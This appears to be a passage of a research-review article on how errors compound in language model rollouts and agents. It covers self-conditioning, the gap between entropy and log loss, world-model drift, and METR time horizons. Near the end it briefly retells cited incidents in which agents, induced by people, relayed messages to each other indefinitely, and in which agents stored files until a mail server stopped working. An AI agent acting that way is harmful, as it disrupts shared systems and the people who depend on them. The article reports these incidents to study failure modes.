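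The model was gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the open model above. On the provider where most runs finished, it returned the correct digest in 21 of 34 runs (62%). If each step had a 99% chance of being right and no error could be undone, only 14% of runs would succeed. The observed 62% corresponds to 99.75% per step. However, the 34 runs exclude 71 other sessions on the same provider that never produced a digest. Some were development runs that the researchers had stopped, and others had looped or ended early. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, or 99.2% per step. The true rate for this setup is presumably between the two.

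Pai and Xian compared each run with the correct sequence of calls. In failed runs, they could trace the damage to a single error, after which every later value was wrong. The most common error was a mistake in shifting the four numbers. Several long runs also jumped from round 39 to round 48. MD5 is designed to spread any change through all the later values, so correct steps after an error could not restore the right digest. These failures are close to the case LeCun's formula describes, in which the first error is final, and they don't require self-conditioning.

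The model also needed its own earlier output to succeed. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, runs collapsed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving that reasoning from gpt-oss's separate reasoning channel into its visible replies did not help. OpenAI designed the model to use that channel, so both changes may simply have given it an unfamiliar format. Even so, the result is a reason not to remove earlier output on the assumption that it can only do harm.

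### When errors accumulate

An error does lasting damage only if later steps depend on it. In the running sum, the ledger's counter and MD5, the model builds each answer on a value from the previous one. In He and colleagues' experiments, the next sentence needed little from the shuffled text, so the model could return to normal prose. Real conversations seem to lie in between. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real multi-turn chats and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Another model, acting as judge, often rated the new replies at least as good as those written with the full history. About 36% of the users' follow-up messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation.

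In one example from the same study, an error did carry over. A user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. With its old reply in context, the model copied a setting that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. However, quality dropped substantially when the researchers also removed the user's earlier messages, so a model can't simply start afresh at every turn.

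An error in the context and an error in the carried state usually occur together, but they can have different effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated them by stopping an agent at 319 points where it had saved a wrong value in a planning task, then letting another model continue with an edited history. The wrong value remained saved in every case.

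| Edit to the history | Remaining entries the next model got right |
|---|---|
| Note that names the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Note of the same length with no useful content | 51% |
| No correction | 50% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten history did harm even though it removed the visible error, so that error wasn't the only problem. The rewrite probably did harm because it hid the fact that there was still something to fix. The honest note and the rewritten history also differ in position and apparent author, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness. Hiding old errors worked in the running sum because the state existed only in the context. An agent that has changed a file or a database needs to know about the mistake to undo it.

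Whether the damage lasts also depends on whether the model has a check that doesn't rely on its own record. The correct count in the ledger and the accurate note about the wrong value were both such checks. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents in a survival game eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but overlooked details and left out steps when nothing signalled a problem. A model's review of its own work is less dependable, as the running-sum and Game of 24 experiments show. *LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating the steps of a long task matters more than shortening the context. Its method still lets the model look a short way ahead, because a completely isolated step lacks the context that would reveal an error.

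These conditions come mostly from synthetic tasks, which make errors easy to count but differ from most writing. In these tasks, each step has one right answer, the state is a few numbers, and a short program could do the whole job. Serval's main experiments used one small model in compressed form, and Pai and Xian also tested only one model. Sinha and colleagues note that their results describe current models and that training on the task might change them. The planted histories may also contain far more errors than a good model would make on its own, so they measure how sensitive a model is to errors, not how often that sensitivity matters in use.

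Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task, and descriptions of failures alone can't rule that out. Self-conditioning is even harder to test for in ordinary prose, because there is no list of correct next words to count errors against.

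## How can divergence across unroll steps reveal derailment?

A program can still look for derailment in ordinary prose by comparing thousands of rollouts with thousands of real texts, one position at a time, to see whether the two groups grow apart:

1. Cut real texts after the same number of tokens, say 128, and keep both the openings and the real continuations.
2. Have the model continue each opening by plain sampling, for as many steps as matter in use.
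3. Choose a statistic that a program can compute at every position. Average it at step t over the rollouts, and separately over the real continuations.
4. Plot both averages against t.

If the model were perfect, its rollouts and the real continuations would be samples from the same distribution, so any statistic would have the same average in both groups, apart from sampling noise. A gap that widens at later unroll steps suggests that the rollouts are drifting away from the data because the model is conditioning on its own tokens.

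If the plot drops rollouts once they end, the late averages cover only the rollouts that kept going, and derailed rollouts may be slower to stop. Braverman and colleagues found examples of failure by picking openings from which their transformer generated unusually long outputs.

### Entropy against log loss

One suitable statistic for any kind of text is the model's loss on each token, also called the token's surprisal. Its two averages are

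$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[-\ln Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[-\ln Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

H_t is the model's entropy at step t of its own rollouts, and L_t is its log loss at the same position in real text. The formulas differ only in where the text comes from, so if Q equals P, the two are equal at every step. Computing them requires the model's probabilities and some real text, but not the true probabilities, which Arora and colleagues had to approximate with a second model when they measured regret.

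*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated if its entropy over its own generations matches its log loss on human text. The difference between the two is the entropy calibration error. A model's entropy is the log loss it would have if text came from its own distribution, so a calibrated model is, on average, as uncertain as its log loss on human text justifies.

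A gap can have two sources. Write h(x_{<t}) for the entropy of the model's next-token distribution after a given prefix. Adding and subtracting its average over real prefixes gives

$$H_t - L_t = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(x_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[h(x_{<t})]\Big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(x_{<t})] - L_t\Big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of continuing the model's own prefixes instead of real ones. It is zero at the first generated token because every prefix is still real. The second bracket is the error in the model's predictions on real prefixes. In the four-word example, the model spreads its probability slightly too evenly, so its entropy is 1.214 nats while its log loss is 1.154, a gap of 0.06 nats before it has generated anything. Plotting the model's entropy on real prefixes as a third curve would separate this error from the effect of the rollout.

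### How large the gap can get

Braverman and colleagues derived a limit on the gap from Pinsker's inequality, which also bounds how far the average of a statistic can differ between P and Q. The statistic must itself have an upper limit, and surprisal has none, since a model can give a token a probability close to zero. They therefore mix in a little noise. If ε is the model's average divergence per token, the altered model writes uniformly random text with probability ε. Every text of T tokens from a vocabulary of M then has a probability of at least ε/M^T, so its total surprisal is at most T ln M + ln(1/ε). The noise raises the total divergence only from εT to about ε(T+1). Applying the inequality and dividing by T gives

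$$\big|\text{log loss} - \text{entropy per token}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The permitted gap is proportional to √(εT). For a vocabulary of M = 50,000 tokens, with ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, it is 4.8 nats per token. Because surprisal is never negative, a sharper form of the inequality applies and halves this to 2.4. With ε = 0.001, the published bound is 15 nats, which is uninformative because entropy can't exceed ln M, or 10.8 nats.

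*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound and describes the mismatch as able to grow without limit. This is possible for a text's total entropy, but not for its entropy per token.

Braverman and colleagues use an example of derailment to show that the bound can't be improved much. Their model writes exactly like the data, except that at each step it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words. With T at 1,000, the hazard and the tiny increase in loss are the same as in the earlier survival example. Yet in rollouts of 1,000 tokens, an average of 37% of the tokens are random. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the average gap is about 2.9 nats.

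The bound allows a gap in either direction and doesn't predict that any particular model will have one.

### What the measurements found

Braverman and colleagues generated more than 500 rollouts from each of four models and took the entropy at the 700th generated word as the long-run value. The table gives this value as a perplexity, along with the gap in nats.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own generations | Gap, nats |
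|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM (recurrent) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM (recurrent) | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 (transformer) | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on real text and the largest gap. This doesn't show that it is the least stable of the four models, because they differ in training text and tokenization. OpenAI had not released WebText, so the researchers used several New York Times articles as real text for GPT-2. Some of GPT-2's rise may come from rollouts that shifted from news to other kinds of web page. Such rollouts would differ from the real continuations but wouldn't necessarily be gibberish.

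Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 newer base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. It received 128 tokens of real text (plus the writing prompt or problem, where there was one) and generated up to 1,024 more. Each curve averages 5,000 samples.

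Log loss on real text stayed flat or fell slightly with position. Entropy in the rollouts started near the log loss and rose as the text got longer. On prose, entropy rose about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones, but on code it rose more slowly for larger models. These models sampled from their full distributions, so the results don't describe chatbots, whose tuning and sampling settings lower the entropy.

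The scoring introduced a small error because the researchers generated text with the full-precision models but computed its probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits. Scoring one model's text with another adds the divergence between them to the measured entropy. This error is probably too small to explain the rise, but it could grow in garbled text, where the two versions may disagree more.

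Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts by entropy and scored them with MAUVE, which measures how similar a set of generated texts is to a set of human ones. Scores fell when entropy was too high or too low. Sample excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B on Wikipedia show both cases. At about 2.5 nats per token, they read like encyclopedia articles. At around 5 nats, one was a disjointed list of drinks and recipes, and at 7.6 nats another was a string of broken symbols and web code. Below 1 nat, the model repeated itself or copied its training text. One such excerpt was a numbered list of tropical storms.

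### A worked example

A simple formula from Cao and colleagues connects these curves to the hazard. Suppose a rollout has entropy H₀ while it is on track, derails permanently with probability q at each step, and has an entropy C nats higher from then on. The average entropy at step t is then

$$H_t = H_0 + C\,\big(1-(1-q)^t\big) \;\approx\; H_0 + qCt$$

where the approximation holds while qt is small. Let the hazard be 0.0005, with entropies of 3 nats on track and 7 off it, so that C is 4.

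| Step | Rollouts derailed | Gap, nats | Gap by the straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 22% | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 2.53 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 92% | 3.67 | 10.0 |

On real text, the chance of derailing adds only 0.0005 nats per token, so the log loss stays at about 3 nats. By step 1,000, the gap between the rollouts and real text is about 1.6 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 97 in the rollouts and 20 on real text. Averaging over all 1,000 steps would give a gap of only 0.85 nats and wouldn't show that it was still growing.

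The early slope, qC, is 0.002 nats per step. A hazard of 0.002 with a jump of only 1 nat would give the same slope, and so would a slow drift that affected every rollout equally, so the average alone doesn't show whether some rollouts got much worse or all of them got slightly worse. To distinguish these cases, one can average each rollout's surprisal over a window of, say, 50 tokens and plot a histogram of the results. In the example, the histogram at step 1,000 would show one group of rollouts near 3 nats and another near 7. A general drift would produce a single group near 4.6.

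### Reading the shape of a curve

The gap is a better guide than the entropy curve alone, because log loss on real text can itself change with position.

| Shape of the gap | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant from the first step | Next-token probabilities too even or too concentrated | Entropy on real prefixes shows the same gap |
| Steady rise that gradually slows | Roughly constant hazard, little recovery | Windows of high surprisal rarely end |
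| Rise that speeds up | Growing hazard, or derailed text that keeps getting worse | The share of rollouts that newly derail at each step |
| Plateau | Recovery balances derailment, or almost everything has derailed | The height of the plateau |
| Fall below zero | Loops, or copying of memorised text | Repeated phrases and matches with the training text |

If rollouts have a constant chance of derailing at each step, the rise can't accelerate, because fewer and fewer rollouts are left to derail. *SOD* (2026) reports an accelerating rise in small models that use software tools, though it measures divergence from a teacher model instead of entropy. The divergence changed gradually while a model wrote plain text but accelerated after several tool calls failed in a row.

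The gap can plateau for two different reasons. Without recovery, the gap in the worked example eventually levels off near 4 nats because almost every rollout has derailed. If a derailed rollout instead has a 0.0045 chance per step of recovering, then by the two-state chain described earlier, a tenth of all rollouts are off track at any late step, and the gap settles at 0.4 nats. It gets 95% of the way there by step 600, so a plot that began at step 1,000 would look almost flat even though rollouts would still be derailing and recovering.

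A falling curve isn't necessarily good news either. A rollout stuck in a loop becomes very predictable, so its entropy approaches zero.

### Divergence from a reference model

When a reference distribution is available, one can measure the model's divergence from it at each step of a rollout. Plotting each step separately avoids the problem with running totals described earlier. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* warns that a student's extra divergence on its own prefixes can be negative, which means the student is closer to its teacher on its own text than on the teacher's.

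Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open models with GPT-4.1 turn by turn and found that the divergence plateaued. In one task, a model played a customer of a shop or an airline. In another, it had to keep to three bullet points and a formal tone through eight turns while requests to break those rules grew stronger. Divergence in that task fluctuated around 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

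These levels are so high that much of the divergence may be a constant difference in style from GPT-4.1, which could hide a small rise. The conversations were also short, and new messages arrived from outside the model at every turn, so they were not open-loop rollouts. Dongre and colleagues also regress the change in divergence on its current level, and take a negative slope as evidence that a force pulls the model back. But noisy measurements of a steadily rising divergence would also produce a negative slope, since a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. Their evidence counts against a rapid runaway within about ten turns, but not against slow drift over thousands of tokens.

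A large divergence at one step doesn't always mark an error. *TISD* (2026) examined 202 failed attempts at programming problems by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B. In responses where the position with the largest divergence from the teacher held about 9% of the total, its divergence was roughly 40 times the average per position. But at that position, the student and teacher often preferred different tokens that played the same role, such as two variable names or two comments.

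### Checking a rollout against a known future

Simulators allow a more direct test, because a recording shows what happened next. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after each action, and developers use its rollouts to train or plan without acting in the real environment. In *Dreamer-SAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a world model on simulated driving. They started it from the same states as 512 recorded stretches of driving and gave it the same actions, so any difference from the recordings couldn't come from a different choice of action.

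Over five steps, the average error in the predicted reward rose more than fourfold, from 0.855 to 3.698. The cosine similarity between predicted and real hidden states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from 0.438 to 0.371. By this measure, most of the disagreement was already present at the first step. A starting similarity of 0.438 is weak support for Li and colleagues' description of the predictions as reliable over short horizons.

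The reward error may also come from a small share of the rollouts. Most rewards in this task are close to zero, but a crash subtracts 40 points. If the model wrongly predicted a crash in 9% of the rollouts and was otherwise right, its average error would be 3.6.

Li and colleagues' driver also performed worse when trained with twenty-step rollouts than with five-step ones, with an average return of 286 compared with 371. Growing model error is a plausible reason, though longer rollouts also increased the share of generated data in the training mix.

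Rollout error can grow much more slowly than this. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured another world model's error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The fraction was 0.066 after one planning step, 0.090 after five, 0.152 after ten and 0.189 after fifteen, with no sudden collapse. The absolute error probably grew faster, because assuming that nothing moves becomes less accurate over time.

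### Why even a perfect model departs from the record

Comparing a rollout with one recorded future is a fair test only if the starting state and the actions nearly determine what happens next. Suppose a person steps left or right with equal probability, and a model simulates the walk with exactly those odds. The simulated walker is on average 11 steps away from the real one after 100 steps, and 113 away after 10,000. The average distance keeps growing even though the model is perfect. Across many runs, however, the real and simulated walkers have the same distribution of positions at every step.

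The same is true of text, where two good continuations of one opening soon differ.

In chaotic systems, trajectories diverge even without randomness because tiny differences grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. At that rate, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 14 Lyapunov times. *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* (2025) points out that this divergence happens however good the model is.

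Researchers on chaotic systems therefore compare distributions. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) starts 500 rollouts from different states, runs each for 50 Lyapunov times, and discards the first five. It then compares 450,000 states from the model with the same number from a highly accurate solution. *Data-Driven Performance Measures using Global Properties of Attractors for Black-Box Surrogate Models* also measures how far the model's trajectories lie outside the attractor, the region where the real system settles. This is close to a test for derailment, since the real system would not stay in such states.

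Pooling all the late states shows whether a model ends up in the wrong places, but not when it went wrong. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) defines the error at each step t as the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of states. This distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It starts at zero because the two distributions are initially the same, and it would stay zero for a perfect model.

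In the driving experiment, too, even a perfect model would mispredict some of the recorded rewards, and probably more of them at later steps, because a car's sensors can't detect what other drivers intend to do. The fourfold rise therefore overstates the model's flaws by an unknown amount. Li and colleagues also compared the distributions of rewards, which is better evidence. The predicted distribution gave too much probability to very negative rewards, such as those for crashes, which a perfect model would not do.

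Comparing entropy with log loss avoids this problem in text because it compares averages over two groups, without matching a rollout to a particular continuation.

### What the entropy curve misses

Matching entropy and log loss curves don't prove that the generated text resembles real text. A model that gives all 50,000 tokens the same probability has an entropy and a log loss of 10.8 nats at every step, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it writes nonsense. A model that predicts words only from how common they are, ignoring context, can also produce matching curves. Both models would have a high log loss, so the gap between the curves is informative only alongside the loss itself.

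Opposite failures can also cancel out. Suppose real text has a log loss of 3 nats, 10% of rollouts have derailed into noise at 7 nats, and 16% are stuck in loops at 0.5 nats. The noise raises the average loss by 0.4 nats and the loops lower it by the same amount, so the gap is zero even though 26% of the rollouts have failed.

Rare failures are hard to see in the average surprisal because they barely change it. If 1% of rollouts derail and their surprisal rises from 3 nats to 7, the average rises by only 0.04 nats. With 5,000 samples and a standard deviation of 3 nats in the surprisal of individual tokens, the standard error at one step is also about 0.04 nats. Averaging over neighbouring steps helps, but counting the rollouts in which some window has a higher average surprisal than 99.9% of windows in real text is more informative. Counting rollouts that contain a window with unusually low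 average surprisal would find the loops.

Fluent falsehoods are the hardest failures to catch with entropy. A Wikipedia-style excerpt from Cao and colleagues has an average entropy of 2.57 nats, within the range they describe as high quality. But it dates a game show's first broadcast to 13 August 2014 and then places "the following evening" on 19 August. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models giving false answers with high certainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) finds that entropy can't separate confident statements about real things from confident statements about invented ones. On questions about citations, the usual link between high entropy and falsehood was reversed.

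The counter in Serval's ledger is probably another such case. It stayed ten too high after one altered line, and the model could keep adding one without becoming less certain. For tasks like this, the same step-by-step comparison works with a different statistic, such as the share of lines with the wrong count, if someone can compute the right answer.

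## Do larger and newer models derail less?

Entropy rose during rollouts in every base model that Cao and colleagues tested, and on prose it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Yet over about three years, the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans, grew from minutes to many hours. These findings are compatible because an agent that runs code and reads the results is a very different system from a base model writing on its own.

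### A token seen only once

To predict how derailment should change with more training data, Cao and colleagues use a deliberately crude model of language:

1. Real text is a stream of independent tokens, and the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The larger α is, the faster frequencies fall off and the less of the text consists of rare tokens.
2. Training consists of counting the tokens in a sample of size m.
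3. In a rollout, the model draws each token as often as it occurred in the sample.
4. If the model draws a token that occurred only once, it derails. The token stays in the prefix, so all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy.

Each token that occurred once has a frequency of 1/m, so the hazard q is the number of such tokens divided by m. A token is likely to occur exactly once if its probability is near 1/m. Under the power law, this happens at ranks around m^(1/α), and the number of tokens in that region also grows as m^(1/α). Dividing by m gives

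$$q \;\propto\; m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

More data makes some rare tokens familiar, but it also adds new tokens that occur only once. When α is close to 1, the two effects nearly cancel. The table gives the hazard from the full formula, which assumes an unlimited vocabulary.

| Training tokens, m | Hazard at α = 1.1 | Hazard at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | 0.94% |
| 1 billion | 17% | 0.094% |
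| 1 trillion | 9% | 0.0094% |

The exponent is −0.09 for α = 1.1 and −0.33 for α = 1.5. Halving the hazard therefore takes about 2,000 times as much data in the first case and 8 times as much in the second.

The hazards are unrealistic for text. The 9% in the last row would mean derailing about every eleven tokens, which no useful language model does. With a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the hazards would instead be too low, because a model trained on trillions of tokens has seen nearly all of them many times. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the power law held only until m reached about a third of the vocabulary size. They suggest that the argument applies instead to rare concepts, since a larger training set will always contain some that appear only once. That seems plausible, but they measured only token frequencies.

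The model also assumes that a single unfamiliar item permanently derails a rollout. The extra entropy summed over L tokens is then about qCL²/2, where C is the jump in entropy after derailment. This total grows quadratically with L, as in the worst case of imitation learning, and depends on the same pessimistic assumption about what follows an error.

### From half a billion to 72 billion parameters

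Cao and colleagues plotted each base model's entropy calibration error, averaged over all steps, against the model's parameter count, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line fitted to these points is the scaling exponent.

| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
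| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means the error is proportional to m^(−0.10). To divide the error by ten, m^0.10 has to grow tenfold, so m has to grow by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion. With an exponent of −0.35, a factor of about 720 is enough.

Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models accumulate error at a similar rate to smaller ones, which describes the older families better than the newer ones. At an exponent of −0.13, a model with 140 times as many parameters, roughly the step from 0.5 to 70 billion, has 53% of the smaller model's error. On code, where the exponent is −0.35, it has 18%. Error falls slowly with size, but the reduction isn't negligible.

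The fit doesn't test the rare-token model directly, because it compares language models with different numbers of parameters, while the rare-token model predicts the effect of more data. The two exponents should agree only if developers increase data and parameters in proportion. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data, so more data can't explain any difference within that family. The match between α and the measured exponents also rests on only three datasets. The formula doesn't apply to Wikipedia, where α is below 1, because it would predict a hazard that grows without limit, and a probability can't exceed 1.

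Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families scale better because their developers added cleaner and less varied text late in pretraining. If so, the choice of data matters as well as the amount. But the developers of three of the four families haven't published enough detail to check this.

The exponent could also be close to zero if larger models derailed less often but ended up in stranger text when they did.

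### A video model that did not improve with more data

Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, looked at training data directly, though for video instead of text. They trained a model on a single pass through 18,000 recordings of the game Minecraft, then gave it 100 real frames and had it generate the next 1,100. The model could see only 20 frames at a time, so it was soon working only from its own output. With standard training, the picture collapsed within a few hundred generated frames.

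The collapse coincided with a sharp drop in effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the model's hidden states use. It is 4 if four directions carry equal weight and close to 1 if one direction carries almost all the weight. Effective rank during generation was highest after the model had seen about 10% of the training data and fell at later checkpoints.

The table shows quality scores for the generated videos, where higher is better. The last two rows are for a model trained with an extra term that keeps its hidden states spread out.

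| Training steps | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, aesthetic quality | 39.6 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Standard training, imaging quality | 46.2 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| With the extra term, aesthetic quality | 44.6 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| With the extra term, imaging quality | 60.9 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.5 |

As training continues, the standard model's scores fall and then mostly recover. They show no gain from more data, but they also don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that longer training only degrades the model. All the checkpoints come from a single run, so data and training time increase together. Separating their effects would require training several models for the same number of steps on different amounts of data.

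The paper attributes the problem to a structural limitation of generating video from earlier output, but the model with the paper's extra term generates video the same way and still improved as training went on. So more data can help a model stay on course, but whether it does may depend on what the training rewards. Low effective rank may also be a symptom rather than a cause, since directly rewarding high effective rank worked no better than standard training.

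### How far agents can now get

METR's time horizon is the main evidence that newer systems perform well on longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people and AI agents attempted the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for other models.

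| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days since 2023. By May, few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

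Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding.

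The individual figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that horizons at 80% are much shorter. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. This supports the growth rate, but a system that fails half the time is still unreliable.

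Increasing the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

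A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a model derails less. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how many tokens the agent writes or how long it runs. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, even if an agent had to solve them all in one rollout.

METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest that chance errors caused only a minority of its failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs an agent six times on each task. If every run had an even chance of going off course, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks, not two thirds. Whether GPT-5 succeeded depended mostly on the task. The horizon can therefore grow because a newer model knows how to do more kinds of task, even if its hazard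 per step stays the same. (Some of the tasks it always failed may be ones on which derailing is almost certain, so this doesn't rule out derailment as a cause.)

AI's performance at work may also be improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could do with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR likewise found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored the work.

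### Where long tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks to find where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several short tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025.

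Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and later for agents working with operating systems and databases. Some decline is unavoidable when every subtask has to succeed, but it would be smooth if each had the same success rate. The sudden drop suggests that later subtasks were harder to begin with or that earlier steps had made them harder.

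Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the failures. Planning errors, running out of memory and forgetting earlier instructions accounted for a substantial share. They conclude from this that larger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments don't test that claim, because they compare two models from different developers rather than different sizes of the same kind of model.

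They also retell incidents from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), a study of an agent system called OpenClaw. In one, people induced two agents to relay messages to each other, and the agents continued indefinitely because neither had a rule for stopping. In another, agents kept saving email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each action was reasonable by itself, but the agents had no record of how much they had stored in total. These cases show that agents can go off course and fail to return, but not how often this happens, and people caused the first one deliberately.

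*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on writing code that builds working 3D machines, some with 4 to 13 stages in which each stage triggers the next. Models working inside coding-agent software, which lets a model act in several steps, produced code that ran nearly every time on most tasks. For models that had to answer in one attempt, the researchers used GPT-6 Astra to fix errors that stopped the code from running. Many more programs then ran, but the scores for whether the machines were well built and worked properly improved only modestly.

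A wrong design can come from a poor understanding of mechanics, so this isn't a test of long rollouts as such, but it does show a limit of outside feedback. When a program crashes, a model can use the error message to repair it, but if two gears don't touch, the program still runs and the model gets no sign that the machine is broken.

### Fewer errors or better recovery

Cao and colleagues fitted their exponents to base models with plain sampling, but agents run on tuned models, many of which reason before they answer. Agents also read the results of their commands, so their runs aren't open-loop rollouts. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are closer to code, where calibration improved fastest, than to prose, where it barely improved.

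Even for code, calibration error falls far too slowly with model size to explain the growth in horizons. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold. If every error were permanent and the number of steps grew in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, the error rate per step would have had to fall 180-fold. At an exponent of −0.35, a model would have to be nearly three million times larger for its calibration error to fall that much. The comparison is rough because calibration error isn't the same as an error rate on tasks, but it suggests that model size alone is unlikely to explain the growth.

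The rest is some mixture of fewer errors per step, better recovery and wider knowledge. Success rates can't separate the first two. In the two-state chain described earlier, a rollout goes off track with probability e per step and returns with probability r. The table starts with e and r both at 0.01.

| Change | On track at a late step | No error in 100 steps | Average time off track |
|---|---|---|---|
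| None | 50% | 37% | 100 steps |
| Half as many errors (e = 0.005) | 67% | 61% | 100 steps |
| Recovery twice as likely (r = 0.02) | 67% | 37% | 50 steps |

Halving the error rate and doubling the chance of recovery have the same effect on the final result. A time horizon can't separate the two because it uses only the success or failure of each run. Telling them apart requires a record of when the first error happened and how long it lasted.

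There is some evidence that models sometimes succeed by making few errors in the first place. METR notes that agents finish tasks faster than people partly because they take fewer actions, and that they often write code in one go where a person would revise it. In the running-sum task, larger models went more turns before their first mistake.

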